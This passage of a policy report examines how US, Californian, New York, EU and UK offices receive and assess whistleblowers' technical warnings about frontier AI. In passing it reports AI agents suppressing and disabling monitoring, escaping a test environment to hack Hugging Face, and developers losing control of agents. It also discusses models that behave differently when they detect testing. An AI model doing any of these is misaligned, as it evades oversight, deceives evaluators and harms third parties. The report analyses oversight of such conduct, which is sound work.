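Beri and Baker give ranges because the sources were often inconclusive. They found that 12 of the 30 had doubted that anyone would act on their report and 5 had not, but the other 13 were unclear. The share who had such doubts is therefore between 40% and 83%, depending on how many of those 13 had them. Among the 17 clear cases, it is 71%.

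Even a precise figure would not show how many people stay silent because they expect nobody to act, since everyone in the sample spoke up. Suppose 100 people discover wrongdoing and 60 of them expect nobody to act. Ten of those 60 report it anyway, and 30 of the other 40 report it too. A researcher who studied the 40 whistleblowers would find that only a quarter of them had expected inaction, compared with 60% of everyone who knew about the wrongdoing.

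Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem. Their sample contains only successful whistleblowers and favours famous ones, which probably explains why just 13% sought anonymity. They tried to compensate by recording what they could about colleagues who stayed silent, but that information was too limited to publish.

They mainly studied how to attract tips, but they also explain why an agency has to evaluate tips well. If an agency punishes companies on the basis of false tips, a company may expect a fine whether or not it obeys the law, and so has less reason to obey. If the agency ignores true tips, insiders learn that reporting is pointless. An office that cannot tell good technical warnings from bad ones risks making both mistakes.

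For processing tips, Beri and Baker mainly recommend giving an AI whistleblower office more staff and money. They cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. At the 2024 volume, each person on a team that size would have to handle two or three tips every working day, many of them from the same two senders. Beri and Baker do not say how many of the AI office's staff should understand AI.

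They also suggest that the office could include an advice body to help potential whistleblowers decide whether they have reasonable cause to think a company has broken a rule. This resembles the hotline idea. Unlike Third Opinion's experts, such a body might be able to hear confidential facts, if the law allowed insiders to share them. But worried employees would have to trust the government enough to contact the body, and judging by Koch's figures, few would.

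### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make that call less risky by protecting employees from retaliation if they report a substantial and specific danger, even when the company has broken no law. In *A Right to Warn*, a 2025 Lawfare podcast, the lawyer Charlie Bullock traced the bill to OpenAI's exit agreements.

The bill does not provide the expertise to assess such reports. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that he hoped its passage would lead to better skills in government, powers to investigate and the freedom to consult outsiders quickly, but he had seen little detail on any of this. An insider would still have to work out which official to tell.

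Technical concerns could also be hard to evaluate in disputes over retaliation. If a company dismissed an engineer for reporting that a model behaves better when it detects that someone is testing it, the company might argue that the behaviour is common and harmless, so the engineer never reported a substantial and specific danger. Whoever decided the dispute might have to judge how serious the behaviour was, or at least whether a competent engineer could reasonably have thought it dangerous.

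Koch also argued that if staff can safely go to a regulator, companies have a reason to fix problems internally before anyone reports them. This argument for legal protection does not depend on officials understanding technical reports. Koch pointed to a Transparency International study that compared the internal systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands in 2019 and 2024 and found large improvements after the EU introduced its whistleblowing rules. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the improvements, but it is plausible that they did.

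For this to work with AI, companies would have to believe that a report to the government could hurt them. If managers have as little faith in officials as the insiders in AIWI's survey did, they may see no need to change. The threat would be more credible if a particular office had the power to question the company and had a few people who could judge its answers.

In 2026, AIWI still described the federal bill as a proposal. By then California had passed SB 53, which AIWI calls the first state law to protect AI whistleblowers.

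## The state offices that receive frontier AI reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives two state offices a part in overseeing frontier AI. Employees can take safety concerns to the attorney general, who enforces state law in court. Companies must report their most serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to wildfires, earthquakes and other disasters.

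California's law covers any developer that uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a large developer breaks its framework or makes a misleading statement about following it, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

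### Who can report what

| Who reports | What they report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a similar colleague with power to investigate |
| Any employee in California | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
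| A developer | A critical safety incident | Cal OES |
| A large developer | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally | Cal OES |
| A member of the public | A critical safety incident | Cal OES |

An older statute, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, protects ordinary employees by forbidding employers to punish them for reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 did not change that statute but made it more useful by adding AI rules whose violations employees can report. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, any California employee can now safely report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a breach of the published framework.

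Section 1102.5 does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. In an example from the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a safety tester finds that a model can help users make a biological weapon, and the company releases the model anyway. SB 53 protects that tester, but only because assessing such risks is part of their job.

A programmer at the same company who came across the test results in an internal chat would probably have no protection unless the release broke a law. An outside tester, like Nathan Labenz with GPT-4, would be worse off because SB 53 protects only employees. An earlier draft would have covered contractors too. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

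An employee who warns Cal OES about a danger that breaks no law may lose SB 53's protection, because the law does not list Cal OES as a recipient for such warnings. It does not list journalists either.

Federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law. A safety tester who describes a secret training method while warning about a danger that breaks no law might therefore be protected from retaliation under SB 53 but lack the federal immunity.

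An employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Under this demanding standard, the employee does not have to prove what the managers were thinking.

### How the catastrophic risk threshold works

The threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage excludes some dangers that most people would consider serious. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 90% chance of causing one that kills 40. The expected toll is 10 deaths for the first model and 36 for the second. Only the first could qualify as a catastrophic risk, because 40 deaths would be below the threshold even if they were certain. The harm must also come from a single incident,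 so a chatbot that contributed to 60 separate deaths would not qualify.

The danger must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that expert help with conventional explosives would fall outside a list like this, even if a terrorist could use that help to kill hundreds.

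The law does not count information that a model provides if people can find it elsewhere in substantially similar form. The comparison that Guha and colleagues made with Wikipedia is therefore now a legal question. A lawyer assessing a tip about biological weapons would need a biologist to say whether the model's answer went beyond the published literature.

SB 53 requires only that an insider have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. The attorney general needs firmer evidence to bring a case.

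### What happens to a report

A covered employee can contact the attorney general through the state's general whistleblower hotline. SB 53 sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the attorney general to investigate. It does require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to any covered employee who uses it.

The attorney general may pass the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. The public cannot obtain it through a records request. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed, with identifying details removed.

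A company must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The form that Cal OES provides must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Cal OES must review reports from companies but can choose whether to review those from the public.

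A short description may be enough to tell an emergency office that someone has stolen a model and people have been hurt, but it is much less useful when a model deceives its developer. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Someone would have to answer four questions to decide whether such an event is reportable.

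| Question | Who could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the model use deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring? | An engineer with the logs |
| Did this happen outside a test designed to provoke deception? | A lawyer with the test plan |
| Did it show an increase in catastrophic risk? | A specialist, and specialists may disagree |
| Was the increase material? | A lawyer, once a specialist has explained its size |

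The company answers all four questions first. If it decides the increase in risk was not material, it files nothing, and Cal OES may never learn that the question arose. SB 53 gives the office no power to inspect a company or demand its logs.

It is unclear how well either office could evaluate what it does receive. SB 53 does not require either one to hire AI specialists, and no public count of such staff is known. Cal OES describes the law's reporting duties on its California Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page, which suggests that cybersecurity staff may handle the reports. They should be able to follow an account of a stolen model, but judging whether a model is deceiving its monitors takes different experience.

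Before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned the governor's advisers that they expected no clear chain of command for assessing a report and getting it to decision-makers unless the state set up procedures in advance. They argued that handling a disclosure properly might matter even more than protecting the person who made it. SB 53 provides places to send reports and rules on secrecy, but it leaves most of the procedure for assessing reports and passing them on to the two offices.

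### An attack outside the definition

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack was the best-known AI incident of SB 53's first year, but the law's reporting rules did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale.

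OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November without waiting for an amendment to SB 53, which did not cover the incident. His lawsuit relies on older, more general laws that gave him authority over it, and press accounts do not list SB 53 among his grounds. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

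He had more trouble checking what had happened. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. But the complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times. No court has yet tested either account.

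Much of the complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures and reports by others, so Bonta's lawyers did not have to work out from raw logs how the agents escaped. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account. A settlement could end the case before the public sees one.

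Insiders could fill some of the gaps sooner. Bonta's office invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward when it announced its subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An employee who knew of a message that OpenAI had left out could tell the state's lawyers exactly what to request, and they could request it without understanding the model.

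### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 that a company broke its own published rules involved a difficult technical question, even though a lawyer should find such allegations much easier to evaluate than reports of a model's strange behaviour.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, meaning it might help cause significant harm through hacking. The framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety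 law*).

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

The attorney general would first have to decide what the framework promised. This is ordinary legal interpretation, and the answer determines how much technical work remains.

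| What triggers the safeguards | Did the model have long-range autonomy? | Were adequate safeguards in place? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk alone | Does not matter | No | Violation |
| High cyber risk and autonomy | No | Does not matter | No violation |
| High cyber risk and autonomy | Yes | No | Violation |
| Either reading | Yes | Yes | No violation |

If the Midas Project's reading is correct, the attorney general can rely on OpenAI's own classification of the model as high risk and does not have to measure its autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so he had an interest in seeing the law enforced, but a court could check his reading against the text.

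A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI had nothing more to publish if its safety report only clarified what the framework already meant, but if the report changed that meaning, the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had followed the rules for making changes.

Under OpenAI's reading, the harder question is whether the model could work independently for long periods. The company said it had no definitive way to measure this, so it used other tests as proxies, and its internal Safety Advisory Group confirmed the conclusion. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. That is a reason for suspicion, but a model can outrank its competitors and still fall short of whatever level of autonomy the framework was meant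 to cover.

The attorney general would need OpenAI's test results and someone who could say whether the proxies were good ones. Experts might disagree about that, as they could about how to score GPT-5.6 Sol. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the necessary autonomy. This argument would be weaker in court, where the attorney general would normally have to prove the violation. Uncertainty about the measurement would then help OpenAI, unless the framework required the company to rule out autonomy before release.

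The last question is whether OpenAI's safeguards, if it had any, were adequate. If the framework named a particular measure, such as monitoring every internal use of the model, a lawyer could check whether it existed. Evaluating a promise to reduce the risk "sufficiently" would require an expert opinion on how well the measures worked.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or lawsuit over the release is known. It is unclear whether the Midas Project followed its public accusation with a formal complaint. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the state's lawyers found the technical question too hard, accepted OpenAI's interpretation, or never opened a case.

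The maximum fine may not have made the case attractive. It is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A ruling on what frameworks mean would be worth more to the state than the fine.

The dispute also exposed a weakness in letting companies write the rules that bind them. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. A company that fears a fine can write a vaguer framework. Bullock and Arnold had seen a similar problem in a suggestion to protect whistleblowers only when a company had violated its own policies. They thought this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring companies to publish and justify material changes, so outsiders can at least see when a company weakens its commitments.

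### New York and its financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53, but according to Kodama and Chen, it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report incidents and requires more detail in their frameworks. The attorney general can sue companies that do not comply.

The shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of acting while an incident is still under way. But a company may need weeks to reconstruct what its agents did, so the first report will often be incomplete, and the officials who read it must know which questions to ask next.

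When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the final version of the act in December 2025, she said it would create an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. This choice has some advantages because DFS already examines private companies, reads confidential records and demands answers. Since 2017 it has also required financial firms to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it knows how to handle early, incomplete accounts of break-ins.

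DFS has much less to draw on when judging an AI model than when judging a bank. A bank examiner can calculate whether a bank has enough capital, using a formula that both sides accept, and can ask other institutions to confirm its balances. There is no accepted formula for catastrophic risk from an AI model, and usually no other institution has a copy of the test records. The SEC's failure to detect Madoff's fraud shows that financial regulators do not always make independent checks even when they can. DFS could hire AI specialists for the new office, but the office will have no record to judge until the act is in force.

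In 2026, before the act took effect, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, issued an alert asking workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. Mondaq lists the laws she said she could use.

| Law | The kind of tip it suits |
|---|---|
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A company hid an incident that it had to report |
| SHIELD Act | A company protected New Yorkers' personal data poorly |
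| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law | An AI system broke into someone else's computers |
| General civil powers | Other violations of the law |

Workers may use the portal to report conduct that is unsafe but legal, yet everything on the list requires some violation. They could report, for example, that a model had started to recognise when testers were watching it, but the tip might not give James's lawyers anything to enforce. It could still help them if the company had publicly claimed that its tests were reliable.

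Some insiders in AIWI's survey raised the problem of not knowing which official to contact. The alert solves that problem, but it contains no information on whether anyone with technical training will read what they send.

### Paying outside auditors to check

A state can also try to get expertise by having specialists outside government examine the companies. Three state measures of 2026 involve outside auditors: California's SB 813 and AB 1405, and Illinois's SB 315. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal to have California's attorney general approve private bodies that would certify AI systems. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

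SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators and to disclose how involved those evaluators were with a new model, but it does not require an independent audit.

An audit before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex could have helped. The auditor would have had to ask what "long-range autonomy" meant and record an answer before anyone accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The attorney general could then have compared the opinion of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group with one from outside the company.

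The objection is that an agency still has to judge the auditor. An official who cannot tell whether a test of autonomy is any good may also struggle to evaluate an auditor, so the agency might only replace one technical opinion it cannot assess with another. The SB 813 proposal would have left the choice of auditor to the attorney general.

Auditors' dependence on client fees makes the problem worse in an industry with so few companies. If three auditors each had two large developers of equal size as clients, an auditor that gave one of them a failing audit would risk losing half its income, while an accountant with 200 clients can afford to lose one. The state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to companies, or by collecting the fees and paying the auditors itself.

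Officials without technical training can still check much of how an audit was done. They could start with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Kodama and Chen summarise. The code calls for evaluators to have adequate access to the model, which may include versions with few safeguards, along with documentation and computing power. It recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. A lawyer can easily find out that an auditor had five days, or saw only the public version of a model. These checks would catch rushed and restricted audits, but not a well-funded audit that measured the wrong thing. To detect that problem, the agency needs at least a few specialists of its own, or a second auditor to repeat some of the tests.

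### Whether California's protections are too narrow

Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, who represent whistleblowers, criticize SB 53 in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). They object that the law covers only the biggest developers and only catastrophic dangers, which leaves out biased hiring software and harm to children's mental health. It also does not, they object, explicitly let whistleblowers recover lost earnings or damages for distress. The federal whistleblower bill would do more to compensate whistleblowers and protect contractors.

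The gap in California's whistleblower protection is mainly for reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of its transparency rules, and Labor Code section 1102.5 protects everyone else who reports a violation. A tester who loses her job after warning the state about a lawful danger can ask a court for an order against the company and for her legal fees, but compensation is less certain.

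Other states use a simpler standard. Illinois's general whistleblower law, for example, protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. It has no 50-casualty threshold and does not specify how the harm must occur.

California's drafters had reasons to keep SB 53 narrow. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and might have vetoed another. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency and carried out the recommendations of the working group Newsom had set up after the veto. The law's findings also mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened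 the law, so compromise probably explains some of its limits better than principle does.

These reasons are more convincing for the duties on companies than for the limits on whistleblowers. A small developer can reasonably object to writing frameworks and quarterly summaries, but it would burden a large developer very little to let a programmer outside the safety team also warn the attorney general without being fired. Companies legitimately fear losing trade secrets, but a confidential report to a state official threatens those secrets much less than a disclosure to the press or a competitor.

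A high threshold might also keep the offices from receiving more reports than they can assess. But anyone can still send a report under SB 53. The threshold only limits who has legal protection afterward, and job titles are a poor guide to who has noticed something important. Extending protection to all employees and contractors would bring in more technical warnings, including mistaken ones, and the attorney general's office would more urgently need someone who can tell which warnings are sound.

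## The European AI Office's whistleblower channel and expert panel

California's two offices receive reports about frontier AI but don't have to employ anyone who can assess them. In the European Union, this job belongs to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It has more help and authority than California's offices: a technical unit, a panel of 60 outside experts, and the legal power to demand access to a company's model and test it.

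The Act also requires companies that put the most advanced models on the EU market to evaluate them, reduce their "systemic risks", keep them secure and report serious incidents. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An insider who thinks a company has neglected one of these risks can therefore report a breach of the law, without having to show that the company misled investors.

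### Who can use the reporting tool

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in late November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). An outside tester, whom SB 53 would not protect, could probably use it too.

Besides reports of law-breaking, the Commission invited information through the channel on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI called the channel the first in the world dedicated to AI professionals. AIWI had some stake in praising the channel because it had advised the Office on the channel's policies, but it acknowledged that it could not verify the protections in practice.

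Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. They also get a secure inbox, where they can follow the report's progress and answer questions without revealing who they are, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The inbox is especially useful for technical tips, because an official who does not understand one can ask the whistleblower to explain it.

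The Office also has two routes for complaints, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Violations within the Office's remit, and other dangerous conduct | Yes |
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office supervises, but not the rules for general-purpose models | No |
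| Downstream channel | Companies that build products on another company's model | The rules for general-purpose models | No |

None of these routes fits a watchdog group with a complaint about a general-purpose model. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without promised safeguards, is neither an insider nor a customer building on the model. It could still write to the Office, but there is no formal procedure for its complaint.

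A business that uses the downstream channel takes a commercial risk, because the company it accuses may be the supplier it depends on. The accused company can see the file when defending itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

### Protection before and after August 2026

For its first eight months, the tool offered secrecy but little legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect people from retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act. Some reports were already protected because they also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, which would have meant the protection already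 applied.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of infringements of the Act, as set out in Article 87, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces. The directive prohibits retaliation. According to AIWI, whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and might show a violation.

The protection covers reports of "infringements", but the tool also accepts reports of dangers that may break no rule. A tester who reports one of these could have trouble claiming protection. This gap is probably smaller than in California, because the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks is broad and a whistleblower who is wrong about whether the company broke it can still be protected.

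Insiders in the United States can use the tool, but AIWI explains that the directive protects only people whose contracts come under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco would have to rely on anonymity or American law. If the information also showed that the company had misled shareholders, the engineer might gain protection by filing separately with the SEC. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California, so this limit could affect a large share of the most valuable tips.

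### From a tip to an order

Suppose that on Monday 7 September 2026 an engineer reports that a model already on sale does worse on hacking tests when it recognises it is being tested, and that the company left this out of its risk assessment.

Three dedicated staff members receive all reports. They must confirm receipt within seven working days, by 16 September, and tell the engineer within 14 working days, by 25 September, whether the Office has authority over the matter. The engineer should hear what the Office has done by early December, or by early March 2027 in exceptional circumstances. These deadlines improve on SB 53, which sets none for the attorney general, but they only require the Office to keep the engineer informed.

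The Office can start by discussing the issue with the provider in a "structured dialogue". The Commission can then send a formal request under Article 91 of the AI Act for the documents that the Act requires the provider to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline, specify what information the Commission wants, and mention the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

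An official has to know what information to request, and a good tip helps most with this. If the Office asked for all the company's hacking tests, it might receive hundreds of pages showing a respectable average. The engineer could tell the Office to ask for the results in two groups, split by whether the model had noted that it was in a test. A lawyer could copy that wording into the request and compare the two averages.

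If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting a board of representatives from the EU's member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model "to investigate systemic risks at Union level" without first showing that the company's documents were inadequate. The Commission can ask for access through an API (the software connection customers use to send requests to a model) or through other technical means, "including source code".

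In this case, the testers could give the model 100 hacking tasks with obvious signs of a test and 100 similar tasks without them. If the model solved 35 in the first group and 60 in the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The result would support the engineer, but the Office would still need specialists to judge how dangerous a model that solves 60 tasks is and whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

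The Commission does not have to employ those specialists, because it can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out any evaluation it has grounds for. All of these experts must meet the panel's criteria. Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules on evaluations and on how it selects the experts. PPC Land reports that the Commission published draft rules on investigations and fines in March 2026.

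At the end of the process, the Commission can order corrections, restrict the model's access to the EU market or impose a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*; Help Net Security). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

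### How the scientific panel raises an alert

The panel can also start this process without a whistleblower. Its members advise the Office on subjects such as measuring what models can do, judging risks and preventing cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*, they serve renewable two-year terms, publish declarations of interest and mostly work in academia. Members include Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal that governments build a secure and technically competent office for reports on frontier AI.

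The panel's strongest tool is a "qualified alert". It can issue one under *Article 90* of the EU AI Act if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the model's provider.

The regulation on the panel, published by EUR-Lex, requires at least a simple majority to support an alert. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule, which calls for a majority "of the members", so a panel of 60 would need 31 votes, and absences would have the same effect as votes against. This protects companies from alerts backed by only a few experts. But specialists are likely to dispute a warning about a new kind of danger, and more than half of the panel would still have to support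 it.

The Commission "may" use its powers after an alert from the expert panel, but it does not have to, and it can investigate a systemic risk without one. An alert mainly helps an official who cannot judge the science, because it replaces one insider's opinion with a reasoned statement that most of the panel has approved, though the official would still have to decide what to do.

It is less clear how a whistleblower's report would reach the panel. The Office restricts who can read reports, and AIWI says the Office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. Technical details can identify a whistleblower, so the Office might have to ask before showing a report to an outside expert. The three staff members would also have to recognise that the report needed an outside expert. AIWI describes the channel as "expert-staffed" but gives no details of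 the staff's training.

The expert panel can ask the Commission to request information from a company, but it has to justify asking. Members who don't know about a whistleblower's tip may have no reason to ask.

The Commission also appointed the panel late. In July 2025 it planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own enforcement powers began, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But it did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so there was nobody to issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

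### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

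One set of requests, on safety and security, covered outside evaluations, how companies monitor models after release, and protection against physical, human and AI-related threats. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office.

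The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a reader about how binding they were. Mondaq explains that when the Office investigates certain AI systems, a company can ignore a "simple" request but risks a fine for a misleading reply. Under Article 91, however, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", and Mondaq describes the August requests as legally binding.

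The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated such incidents as the Act's first test. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

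The outcomes of tips are not public, and the Commission's page on the tool does not give the number of reports received, so outsiders cannot tell whether a tip prompted any of the August requests. No qualified alert, model evaluation, restriction or fine under these powers is publicly known either. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and confidential work may be under way.

### Where practice falls short of the design

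The Office's authority is much clearer than that of any American agency, but it may not extend to models that have yet to reach the market, when an insider's warning would be most useful. The Act does not cover research, testing or development of models "prior to their being placed on the market", according to the text in ETO AGORA. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but given this exclusion, it is doubtful that it can evaluate a model the company has only used internally. After an accident during a test, a lawyer would first have to find out whether each model involved was already on the market.

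The Office's ability to understand a report depends on a small staff. The unit that uses the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and some of them may be unable to test a model. Michael Barr's team of seven took 15 months to report on one Toyota's throttle software. A unit of 36 could run only five investigations of that size at once, even if everyone in it was an engineer with no other work.

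The Commission also pays its staff on fixed salary grades, so it cannot easily outbid an AI company for an engineer. The panel partly solves this because its members can advise the Office without giving up their jobs. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing as well. The Office is therefore better able than California's offices to recognise a serious warning, provided the warning reaches the right person.

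The Office has the formal power to check a report independently, but its known inquiries so far have relied on the companies' own answers. The UK AI Security Institute has experts but few legal powers, so it cannot insist on such a check. Evidence of the relevant incidents may also be in logs that only the company holds. Amendments in 2026 gave the Office powers of inspection and sealing, but PPC Land connects these with AI systems such as those inside Google's and Meta's platforms. Article 92 provides for access to a general-purpose model and does not mention visiting the company.

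The Commission also has strong remedies but may hesitate to use them. A Commission official promised providers a "constructive dialogue" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the July attack on Hugging Face with "silence". Researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

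The Commission has political reasons to be cautious. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Better engineers would help the Commission defend a decision against an American AI company but would not protect it from trade retaliation.

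## The UK AI Security Institute, which has experts but few legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could probably understand most technical warnings from an AI company's staff, but unlike the European AI Office, it cannot require the company to answer questions. The British government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models before and after release, and renamed it in 2025.

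### How the institute got its staff and its access

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of about £66 million, according to a Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint republished in September 2026. The staff came from universities, AI safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. According to the column, the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025. This is probably a grant for several years, since it would cover about three and a half years at £66 million a year.

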